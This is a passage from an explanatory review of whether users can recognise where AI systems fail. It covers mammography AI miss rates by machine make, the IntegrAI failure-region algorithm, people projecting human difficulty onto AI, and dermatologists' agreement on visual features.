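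Failing to recognize the AI's mistakes is therefore only one of several things that limit decisions. Help with recognition benefited people who could tell two woodpeckers apart but had been deferring to the AI. It did little for people who had no better answer of their own, or who already caught the AI's mistakes. There may be another obstacle, since participants in the hotel review task had both a warning and an easy way to act on it, yet did no better on the cases it marked.

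## Can users see the features that define a failure region?

In the hotel-review task, the software marked every affected case. Users who have only a failure description must find those cases themselves, so they must be able to tell whether a case has the feature it describes. That feature may be missing from the screen, too subtle to see, visible only to an expert, or a fact about how developers trained the AI. Sometimes it is part of the answer the user is looking for.

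### Features missing from the screen

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI program on 22,673 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from a Swiss cancer-screening programme that used three makes of X-ray machine. The AI scored each mammogram from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a stronger suspicion of cancer, and the researchers counted scores of 23 or more as flags.

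| Machine | Median score, all mammograms | Median score, cancers found at screening | Cancers flagged, including those diagnosed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 75 | 67 of 74 (90.5%) |
| GE | 8 | 74 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Philips | 3 | 28 | 23 of 35 (65.7%) |

The AI missed about a third of the cancers on Philips images and about a tenth on the others. The exact miss rate for Philips is uncertain because there were only 35 cancers from that machine, but the AI's scores on Philips images were clearly lower.

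Radiologists typically read images from different machines, and neither they nor the programme's organisers knew at first that the scores differed between machines. A radiologist could study the tissue in a Philips image carefully and still not learn that the score beside it was too low. Displaying the machine's make next to the score would help once someone had discovered the problem. Using a separate cut-off for each machine would spare radiologists the judgement, but it raised the share of cancers flagged on Philips images only to 77%. The researchers also had to choose and test the cut-offs on the same mammograms, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

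Not every AI is sensitive to the make of the machine. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found that a different program detected between 76.9% and 79.9% of cancers on each of three makes of machine in the UK. The relevant feature can also be more obscure than the make. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* lists many software versions on one manufacturer's machines, and warns that changing the version may alter how an image looks to a clinician or an AI.

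### Features that software can detect and people may not

Users can also miss a feature that is in the image. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) reports that neural networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays did significantly worse, in three of five comparisons, on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new ones from the hospitals that supplied their training data. The networks could also identify the hospital system and department an X-ray came from with extremely high accuracy. Some of the clues to an X-ray's origin are visible. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) shows X-rays with hospital tokens, which are markers that a network can use as a shortcut but that a radiologist has no medical reason to pay attention to.

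Other features are harder to see. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports that a network can learn a patient's age, sex and body mass index from a single chest X-ray, with an AUROC of at least 0.90. The AUROC is the probability that the network scores a random patient who has a characteristic higher than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. If an AI erred more often on patients with a high body mass index, a doctor with only the X-ray might not know which patients those were. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured what networks can extract from an image, not what doctors fail to see. In a hospital, the doctor could also look up the patient's age and weight in the medical record.

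### Features only an expert can see

Sung Eun Song and colleagues examined 1,097 invasive breast cancers and found that a commercial AI had missed 154 of them, or 14%. Radiologists judged that 95 of the missed cancers were visible enough to act on. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, lists the reasons for these misses: dense breast tissue (56 cancers), a location outside the usual breast area (22), architectural distortion (12) and amorphous microcalcifications (5). Architectural distortion is tissue pulled out of its normal pattern, and amorphous microcalcifications are tiny, indistinct specks of calcium. A radiologist warned about these two signs can look for them, but a patient given the same warning and a copy of her mammogram could do very little with it.

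The people who write failure descriptions are limited in the same way. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) notes that auditors' success in finding regularities in a model's output depends critically on whether they can see the differences. Non-specialist auditors may therefore never describe a failure that only a specialist would notice.

### Facts about the training data

Blum and colleagues hypothesize that the AI they studied did badly on Philips images because it had seen too few of them in training. An executive at the company that makes the AI told them that the training set contained around 6 million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company had published no detailed account of it. Differences in image quality or processing could also explain the result.

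If they are right, "the AI is less reliable on images unlike its training data" would be true, but radiologists couldn't apply it because they have never seen the millions of images in that data. Someone with a list of the machines could turn it into "be careful with Philips images", which a radiologist can follow if the screen shows the make. Blum and colleagues ask AI companies to publish such lists, along with the ages and ethnicities of the people in the training images.

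### Regions defined by the true answer

A radiologist can apply the warning "the AI misses small tumours" to a mammogram only if they know it contains a small tumour. Until they find one, the warning gives them no reason to treat that mammogram differently from the thousands that show healthy tissue. Once they find it, they already have the answer, and the warning can only help by stopping them from abandoning their finding because the AI didn't flag it.

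The research behind such warnings starts from cases where the diagnosis is already known, unlike those a radiologist reads at work. For *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) selected 26 mammograms with confirmed cancer on which an AI and at least one earlier human reader had disagreed. The AI had missed 15 of the cancers, with a median size of 9 mm, and human readers had missed the other 11, with a median size of 21 mm. One radiologist measured each lesion at the place where most of 14 others had marked it, guidance that a radiologist at work does not have.

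The study also doesn't show that the AI misses small tumours more often than large ones, because it compared the AI's misses with human misses and not with the tumours the AI found. Song and colleagues did find that the tumours their AI missed tended to be smaller and lower-grade, and to have receptors for certain hormones. Pathologists determine grade and receptor status by testing a tissue sample, so these features are known only once the patient has a diagnosis.

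A warning about the AI's output avoids this problem, because users see the output before they decide. The two types of warning use different fractions:

- error rate by true answer = missed cancers ÷ all cancers
- error rate by output = missed cancers ÷ all mammograms the AI did not flag

In the Swiss data, the AI missed 21 of 130 cancers, or 16%. It left about 18,460 mammograms unflagged, and about one in 880 of these contained a missed cancer. A radiologist can't tell which mammograms have cancer, so they can't tell where the seemingly serious 16% miss rate applies. They can apply the one-in-880 rate to every unflagged mammogram, but it gives them almost no reason to doubt any particular one. A warning about flagged mammograms would be more informative, since about 97% of those showed no cancer.

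Output-based warnings work better when the thing the AI overlooks is common. In the Stall Catchers game, for example, the assistant that tended to overlook stalled vessels was wrong on about a third of the videos it labelled as flowing. The traffic-light card could also have included a warning of this type, alongside its 62% for images with one to four lights, which is a figure by true answer. About half of the images contained no light, so the card's figures imply roughly the following for every 100 images:

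| | Model's output: "light" | Model's output: "no light" |
|---|---|---|
| Image has a light | 35 | 15 |
| Image has no light | 7 | 43 |

The model was therefore wrong on about 26% of the images where its output was "no light" (15 of 58) and 17% of those where it was "light" (7 of 42). Participants could have used these figures without counting any lights. But 26% is only slightly above the model's overall error rate of 22%, and well below the 38% for images with few lights. The card also gave the model's accuracy for some features that people could check without looking for traffic lights, such as daytime or overcast weather (75%) and few pedestrians (76%), but these figures were close to the overall accuracy of 78%.

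A warning can also combine the output with something the user can check. The Radiological Society of North America's article *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* quotes Song's advice to review the AI's output first and then re-examine the areas where it tends to miss cancers, such as dense breasts. A radiologist can judge density without finding a tumour. But the radiologists in the Swiss programme classed 45% of women as having dense breasts, so this advice would apply to nearly half of all mammograms.

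Radiologists seem to cope better with false flags than with missing ones. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten British mammogram readers to assess 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, their median specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can examine the spot that a false flag marks and reject it, but when the AI misses a cancer, they have no marked spot to check.

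Oddly, wrong flags went together with better decisions, and this may have been because the readers stopped worrying about other parts of the image that the AI hadn't marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI and only two did with it. Nobody had taught these readers a description of where the AI fails, so the experiment shows how a missing flag affects people but doesn't measure how often they fail to recognise a known failure region.

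Warnings about visible outputs are also risky, because people can easily apply them too widely. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI read each mammogram first and a person read it second. The second readers missed 45 cancers, 13 of them after dismissing a correct flag from the AI. A reminder that most flags are false could make such mistakes more common.

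### How IntegrAI finds a region

Software that looks for failure regions can produce regions whose defining features nobody can see. IntegrAI, the algorithm behind the onboarding lessons of Mozannar and colleagues, defines each region by a set of distances. It works as follows:

1. It turns each case into an embedding and adds the AI's output to this list of numbers. Call the combined list x.
2. It chooses a centre c, a radius γ, and a weight w for each number in the list. A case is inside the region if √(Σ wⱼ²(xⱼ − cⱼ)²) < γ, which means that its weighted distance from the centre is smaller than the radius.
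3. It adjusts the centre, radius and weights to find a region where a single recommendation, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent as many errors as possible compared with what people did before. It tries both recommendations and keeps the better one.
4. It repeats the search for further regions that fix errors the earlier ones left.

The algorithm also aims for regions of moderate size in which most cases call for the same recommendation. In one set of tests, Mozannar and colleagues set the target size at 1% to 20% of all cases and the target agreement at 80%.

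People can't see an embedding, so the algorithm relies on the hope that images with similar embeddings also share something people can put into words.

### What the description loses

A language model then writes the description, using a short caption of each image instead of the image itself. It receives the captions of 15 random cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and summarises what sets the first group apart. The program turns this summary into an embedding too and uses it to find two counterexamples: the case outside the region that most resembles the summary, and the case inside that resembles it least. The program adds both captions to the lists, and the model writes a new summary.

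The first summary for the region of night highways without cars was "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather", which doesn't mention the absence of cars. A user with this description would wrongly place a night highway full of traffic inside the region, which is a false alarm. Anyone can see whether a road is empty, so the feature was visible in the image but lost in the captions.

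The program's first counterexample from outside the region was a city street at night with many cars, and this contrast added traffic to the description. The final version includes the phrase "clear and uncongested highway", which is better but not the same as "no cars", since a highway with three cars on it is uncongested but lies outside the region.

Contrasting cases also helped in a simpler test, in which the program had to describe a set of photographs that all contained a certain object. For photographs with apples, it produced "fruit" when given only examples from the set and "apple" when also given examples from outside it. The average gain was small, though. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the right word, the score rose from 65 to between 66 and 68.

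Automatic scores of this type can also be higher for the worse description. A rival program called SEAL described the empty night highways as "Highway Nighttime Weather Conditions", which doesn't mention traffic. That description scored higher than IntegrAI's on standard measures of caption quality.

### How well the regions matched known ones

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether IntegrAI and three other methods could recover artificially created regions. They simulated an AI and a person who were each right on 95% of cases in some regions, 60% in others and 75% everywhere else. They defined the regions by simple labels, such as night-time or the subject of an exam question.

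The table shows the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely two groupings of the same cases agree. It is based on how many pairs of cases both groupings put together or both keep apart, corrected for chance. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0.

| Method | Road images | Exam questions | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| DOMINO | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
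| K-means | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Double-greedy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

All of the methods did poorly, and on the road images they were barely better than chance. IntegrAI did best on the other two datasets, and on all three by a second measure that doesn't correct for chance. The task was difficult because an AI's errors show only a faint pattern when it is right 60% of the time in one place and 75% in another. But the methods mostly failed to find the regions even though they were defined by labels that people would understand.

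A computer can use a region that doesn't match any feature people would name. In a separate test on road images, Mozannar and colleagues simulated a team that followed each method's recommendations automatically. The team made errors on 17.8% of images with IntegrAI and on about 19% with the other methods. A person with only a vague description of the region may not get this benefit.

Stringham and colleagues tested the descriptions directly by checking whether each method identified school mathematics skills and exam subjects on which various language models were known to be weak. Another language model rated how well the descriptions matched these weaknesses, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a human judge's. IntegrAI's average ratings ranged from 2.40 to 3.25. The researchers found that descriptions rated 3 often left out key aspects and could mislead,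 whereas those rated 4 were generally detailed enough.

A much simpler method often did better. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, all the questions that the tested model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. The average ratings reached 4.47 on the mathematics exam questions but fell as low as 2.17 on health questions. The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks because every subject in that set counted as a weakness, so a method could do well just by listing the subjects it saw. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to IntegrAI, which the researchers had to adapt because it looks for differences between people and an AI, not for the AI's errors alone.

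### Features anyone can check

Users can recognise some failure regions without expertise or knowing the right answer. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, studied a way for ordinary users to tell developers how an AI had failed. One of their examples is a smartwatch that miscounts steps on a treadmill. People know when they are on a treadmill, so they could apply a warning about miscounts there. After interviewing ten AI practitioners, the researchers concluded that such reports suit only tasks where users understand the input and see the output directly. The same conditions probably apply when users have to recognise a failure that someone else has described.

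A hand at the edge of a camera image is another feature that is easy to check, but only for someone who can see the image. *TouchScribe* (2026) presents a system that follows a user's hands through a camera and describes the objects they touch. Its hand tracking may fail when the edge of the image cuts off some of the fingers, or when an object or the other hand covers them. The system is meant for people who explore objects without sight, so its users can't check the image for these problems and would need a sound or vibration to warn them.

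The gesture recogniser in *Ultra-Range Gesture Recognition using a Web-Camera in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reads hand signals from many metres away. Its documented mistakes include misreading a thumbs-up in poor light, a thumbs-down from someone with both hands raised, and a thumbs-down from someone who was mostly hidden. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the recogniser fails in these conditions. The person signalling could notice all three conditions, but may not need to, because the recogniser's confidence was low each time (between 35% and 51%) and the system can keep taking new pictures until its confidence is high.

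## Do people confuse what is hard for them with what is hard for the AI?

Some failure descriptions refer to difficulty. A user might learn, for example, that a chatbot often fails at "hard maths questions" or "complex problem solving". The user can't see how hard a question is for the AI, so they will probably judge by how hard it would be for a person. If the two differ, the user will override the AI on questions that are hard only for people and trust it on questions that are hard only for the AI.

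### Predicting an AI's mistakes from human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for judging what is hard for an AI by what is hard for people. They gave adults online 414 multiple-choice maths questions from an international school test, and measured each question's human difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. People answered 67% of the questions correctly, and a 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly. Human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. ChatGPT failed on roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, including those that almost everybody got right.

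The researchers then asked 911 people to solve ten of the questions each and to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. The estimates averaged about 90% for the easiest questions and 65% for the hardest, so people overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. As difficulty rose, their estimates fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. But among the tenth of this group who thought most highly of other people's maths, the estimates fell at about the same rate as those for ChatGPT. The slower fall for ChatGPT might mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto an AI, but it may also partly reflect a belief that machines are good at maths.

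Dreyfuss and Raux describe the substitution with a simple formula:

- perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

A person with λ = 1 judges what is hard for the AI entirely by human standards, and a person with λ = 0 knows exactly what is hard for it. The experiment may have raised λ, because participants had to solve each question just before they judged the AI. The researchers point out that projecting human difficulty onto an AI can also be reasonable for someone who knows little about it. The projection misleads less when human difficulty closely matches the AI's.

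People seem to project more onto AI than their own sense of what is hard. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people project their own choices onto generative AI about as strongly as onto other people, but predict other people's choices more accurately.

### How closely the two kinds of difficulty match

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found a closer match between human and AI difficulty than Dreyfuss and Raux did. They tested 32 language models, up to GPT-4, on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a list. They rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail it. For example, adding 24427 and 7120 scored 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50. Models generally gave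 fewer correct answers as these ratings rose.

People's sense of difficulty was a poor guide to where a model was reliable, though. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest items, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. A user who assumed the AI would get easy questions right would have missed many errors.

In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The models' errors were rare and people were good at catching them only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, probably because anyone can check an anagram by comparing letters. People could tell which items were difficult, but they didn't reject more answers as difficulty rose. Zhou and colleagues see this as over-reliance. Most of the people were not experts, though, so they may also have had no way to tell whether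 a particular answer was wrong.

The models in that study are old, and none of them used the extended reasoning that is now common. More recent work mostly finds a weaker match. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the test results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

- chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

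Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty, so a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when θ equals β. The paper compared β with school grade, expert ratings, answer length and other measures based on people's idea of difficulty. Most correlations were weak or absent. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition maths problems. But answer length and school grade are crude measures of how hard people find a question, which could explain some of the weak correlations.

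*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) had a much better measure, the official error rates from hundreds of thousands of students on 339 maths questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. These error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they reasoned at length first. The match might be closer across the whole exam, since the easiest questions had no published error rates. Models with nearly the same score could also fail on different questions, one on those that students found hard and another on easier ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 99.4%, making about two errors, so it had hardly any failures to warn users about on this exam.

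A match of this strength wouldn't help a user much. Suppose that the failure region is the quarter of questions on which AI models do worst, and that a user suspects the quarter that people find hardest. If both kinds of difficulty follow a bell curve and one explains 18% of the variation in the other, even a user who judges human difficulty perfectly will recognise only about 44% of the failure region and will wrongly suspect about 19% of the other questions. The suspected questions are also the ones that people are least able to answer, so a user who overrides the AI will often replace one wrong answer with another. The AI failures that the user misses are on questions that people find easier, where the user's own answer would have been more help.

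The match also varies by task and by model:

- *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles. Accuracy was generally higher on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts got wrong.
- *AraLingBench* (2025) reports a median accuracy of 58% on Arabic language questions that people had rated easy, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones.
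- *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on deliberately confusing computer code. The difficulty for four reasoning models correlated moderately with human difficulty (0.30 to 0.47), but for models tuned for coding or for following instructions the correlation was close to zero.
- *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade pupils' short answers, found that disagreement between human graders did not reliably predict where the AI would grade badly. It advises against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty".

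Even a user who knows what is hard for one AI might be wrong about another. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense questions that each contained a trap, such as a missing prerequisite. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to fail on different questions from the other models. How natural a question sounded was also unrelated to how hard it was for the models.

### What people infer from a single answer

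People also form expectations by watching an AI at work. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The researchers then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked whether this changed their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to change it.

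Some of the changes in confidence were mistaken. After seeing Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solve an economics problem about saving and spending, people became more confident that it could work out a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. A person who can do the economics can nearly always do the arithmetic, so we would expect this mistake if people were projecting human difficulty onto the AI.

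Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict how people's beliefs would change, and used its predictions to score eight language models. If y is 1 when a model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and b is a person's predicted belief that it will be correct, the score for one question is

- y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

They averaged these scores and divided by the highest possible average, so a perfect result is 1. A larger α gives more weight to the model's wrong answers. Each α corresponds to someone who uses the AI only when their confidence is at least α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

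| Model | 50% confidence needed | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and the worst when wrong answers counted most heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can give people false confidence. People see it answer one question correctly and expect it to succeed on others where it fails.

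The table shows the reversal, but it is small. The score in the last column depends almost entirely on how confident people are when the model is wrong. A score of 0.379 means that when GPT-4 was wrong, people had given it a little over a 60% chance of being right, and the figure for Alpaca was about the same. The gap of 0.013 comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and could be due to chance. BERT also predicted these beliefs from a survey about unnamed models, and people who use one model for months may learn to judge it better.

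### Errors on easy and hard diagrams

If people judge an AI by human standards, failures on easy tasks should put them off more than failures on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026). They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed on one, three or five of these, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each. They earned $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool.

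The average bid fell as people saw more errors, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen failures on hard diagrams bid $0.25, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Failures on easy diagrams did significantly lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five failures on easy diagrams also led to lower bids than five on hard diagrams, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

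The result is evidence against a large effect of easy failures on reliance, but it doesn't rule out a small one. In the maths experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people who saw ChatGPT fail on an easy question lowered their expectations by an estimated 5 percentage points or so more than those who saw it fail on a hard one. With a $0.50 reward, that difference would be worth 2.5 cents, but Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents.

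The experiment also gives little evidence about whether people can recognise the cases where the tool fails, because its main tests compared average bids over all the new diagrams. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid low on those and high on complex ones, and someone who had learned that it fails on complex diagrams should do the reverse. Their average bids could be the same even if both recognised perfectly which diagrams the tool would fail on.

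Dreyfuss and Raux did find an effect on use in a different setting. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers and two useless ones from a parenting chatbot. For one group, the useless answers were misunderstandings that a person might make, and for the other they were stranger. For example, when the question was which car seat to buy, the first group might see advice on where to install the seat, and the second might see advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. The stranger errors made people less willing to use the chatbot, although it was usually accurate.

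### People who know which cases are hard

None of these experiments taught people that an AI fails on "hard" cases and then checked which cases they took to be hard. The closest is another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which a coloured border showed participants whether a maths question was at grade-school level (blue) or high-school level (green). People got 78% of the blue questions and 23% of the green ones right. The AI scored 66% on both, so the best policy was to give the blue questions to a person and the green ones to the AI.

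Participants made 60 of these choices and learned after each one whether the person or AI they had picked was right. They then decided who should answer ten more questions of each colour. When the researchers presented the AI as an assistant called Morgan, 55% of participants chose the best policy and 34% gave every question to the AI. When they presented it as a "black box" and avoided human-like language, 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave every question to the AI.

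These participants didn't need to recognise the type of question, and many still chose badly. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to projection: people who see that the AI beats humans on hard questions conclude that it must also beat them on easy ones. But each group had fewer than 60 people, and an earlier, larger sample did not show the improvement in best choices. The black-box presentation also lowered people's opinion of the AI in general, although the difference in how many assigned everything to it remained after the researchers adjusted for initial beliefs. Finally, the AI was just as accurate on the blue questions as on the green ones, so the blue questions were not strictly a failure region. Participants had to discover that people did better on them, which is harder than applying a warning they already have.

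Teaching may stop people from projecting their own sense of difficulty onto the AI when it names the kinds of questions the AI gets wrong, as the lessons by Stringham and colleagues did with global facts. A warning about "hard questions" would have left participants to decide which questions were hard, and they might have kept trusting the AI with simple facts.

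## What happens when the edge of a failure region is unclear?

A warning about "hard questions" is also weak because it doesn't specify how hard a question must be before the warning applies. "Blurry photographs" and "complex problems" are vague in the same way. Two users can see a photograph equally well and still disagree about whether it counts as blurry.

The edge can also be unclear when the description is precise. Anyone can tell whether a sharp photograph shows between one and four traffic lights. But the model in the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues was still right on 62% of such images, so its successes and failures were mixed inside the region. While a vague description makes it harder to recognise a case, this mixing can make a correct warning look wrong, because the user keeps meeting cases that the AI handles well.

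### Different descriptions of the same failures

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied how people describe failure regions. They showed 12 groups of 20 photographs to each of 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Every photograph in a group contained the same type of object, such as a giraffe or broccoli, and an image model had failed to detect it in many of them. For each group, the student described one kind of photograph on which the model seemed to fail, and marked the photographs that fitted the description.

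Two programs, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, assembled 40 of the 60 groups by looking for similar images with many errors. The other 20 were random samples of the model's errors. Three students described each group, which produced 180 descriptions.

All three students wrote equivalent descriptions for only 10 (25%) of the 40 groups the programs had assembled. Two of the three agreed on another 18 groups, and all three differed on the remaining 12. In one group where all three agreed, they noticed broccoli on pizza.

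These figures are not a miss rate, because the students had to work out what a set of failures had in common, whereas a user with a failure description only needs to apply it. Many of the disagreements were probably about which feature mattered rather than where its edge was.

The researchers faced a problem closer to the user's when they had to apply the descriptions themselves. Two annotators judged which of 120 pairs of descriptions applied to the same images. At least one annotator considered 48 pairs equivalent, but both did so for only 26. The 25% figure therefore depends on a lenient rule that counts two descriptions as the same if either annotator did.

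Johnson and colleagues also searched for new photographs that fitted each description, and wrote a guide for deciding which ones did. For "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", the photograph had to show at least one person, and either the person had to be holding food or the giraffe had to have food in its mouth. A user with only the original description would have to make up rules like these while making decisions.

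The students' instructions had asked for unambiguous wording, giving "small tennis rackets" as a bad example and suggesting "tennis rackets designed for children" instead. Language models can produce vague descriptions too. When Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o another model's written reasoning along with its wrong answers, the results were mixed. The average rating of the descriptions of Claude 3 Opus's maths errors, for example, fell from 3.92 to 3.00 out of 5. In such cases, the descriptions tended to refer more to a problem's complexity or number of steps and less to mathematical concepts.

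### Whether the descriptions were correct

Johnson and colleagues found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model was more than 20 percentage points less accurate on matching photographs than on a comparison set showing the same type of object. Seventy descriptions (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for groups from DOMINO, 49% for groups from PlaneSpot and 35% for the random samples.

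Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were about as likely to be correct as descriptions of the programs' groups overall (60% compared with 61%). The researchers suggest that the programs select failures from a larger set. A group might show a dozen photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out many more that it got right. Everyone could then agree on a description and apply it easily, but it would describe a mixed region or no failure region at all.

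The result also depended on how the researchers chose matching photographs. In two further analyses, they compared the model's accuracy on matching photographs with its accuracy on all photographs of the object. When they searched for photographs most similar to the description, 37% of descriptions were correct. When they searched for photographs that fitted the description much better than they fitted the object's name alone, 68% were correct. The second search let them test more descriptions, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same set of descriptions.

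In a small check with five descriptions, the model detected the object in 47% of the matching photographs from the first search and 30% of those from the second. Two users could therefore apply the same warning correctly and form different impressions of how weak the model is.

### How far doctors agree on what they see

There is better evidence about applying descriptions from medicine, where doctors use checklists of visual features. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, had five dermatologists examine 200 magnified photographs of skin lesions and record features that help to diagnose melanoma. No AI was involved. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

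- kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The last column of the table shows how often two observers with that kappa would agree if half of the lesions had the feature.

| Feature | Kappa | Approximate agreement between two observers |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 | 78% |
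| Asymmetrical structure (yes or no) | 0.49 | 75% |
| Irregular globules | 0.38 | 69% |
| Irregular blotches | 0.37 | 69% |
| Blue-black pigmentation | 0.18 | 59% |
| Structureless brown areas | 0.05 | 53% |

Suppose an AI often misjudges lesions with irregular blotches, and half of all lesions have them. Two of these dermatologists would disagree on roughly three lesions in ten about whether the warning applied, even when looking at the same magnified image. Two observers can agree more often at the same kappa if a feature is rarer, because they will agree on the many lesions that clearly lack it.

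Experts may disagree about whether a feature is present even when it is well defined. The researchers consider blue-black pigmentation well defined, but the five dermatologists' agreement on it was low, with a kappa of only 0.18. They agreed more on asymmetry when the question was simpler. Kappa was 0.49 when they judged whether a lesion's structure was asymmetrical, and 0.36 when they judged whether it was asymmetrical along zero, one or two axes. Two of the five had less than five years' experience with these images, and the researchers expect non-experts to disagree even more. They recommend that checklists for non-experts include only features that most dermatologists can easily identify.

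Other doctors have agreed more closely. In *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians*, two observers reached kappas between 0.55 and 0.80 on features that included asymmetry and irregular streaks around the lesion's edge. Agreement can vary from one doctor to another. *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* compared dermatologists with a colleague who had more than 20 years' experience. On atypical blotches, two had a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 with this colleague, three between 0.41 and 0.60, and one between 0.61 and 0.80. The studies used different lesions and observers, so they don't show why some doctors agreed more than others.

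### How vagueness makes a warning look wrong

A vague description of a failure region leads users to miss cases inside it and to raise harmful false alarms about cases outside it. It can also make the AI seem more reliable inside the region than it is, because users mistakenly include cases from outside it.

Suppose a user recognises 80% of the cases in a region and mistakes 20% of the cases outside it for cases inside. A kappa of 0.37 implies roughly these rates if half of all cases have the feature and observers make independent mistakes, equally often in both directions. Suppose also that the region contains 100 of 1,000 cases, and that the AI is wrong on 60% of cases inside it and 5% of cases outside.

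| | Cases the user suspects | AI errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 80 | 48 |
| Outside the region | 180 | 9 |
| Total | 260 | 57 |

The AI is wrong on only 22% of the cases the user thinks are in the region (57 of 260). If the warning gave the true figure of 60%, the user might reasonably conclude that it was exaggerated or out of date.

### The Marvin experiments

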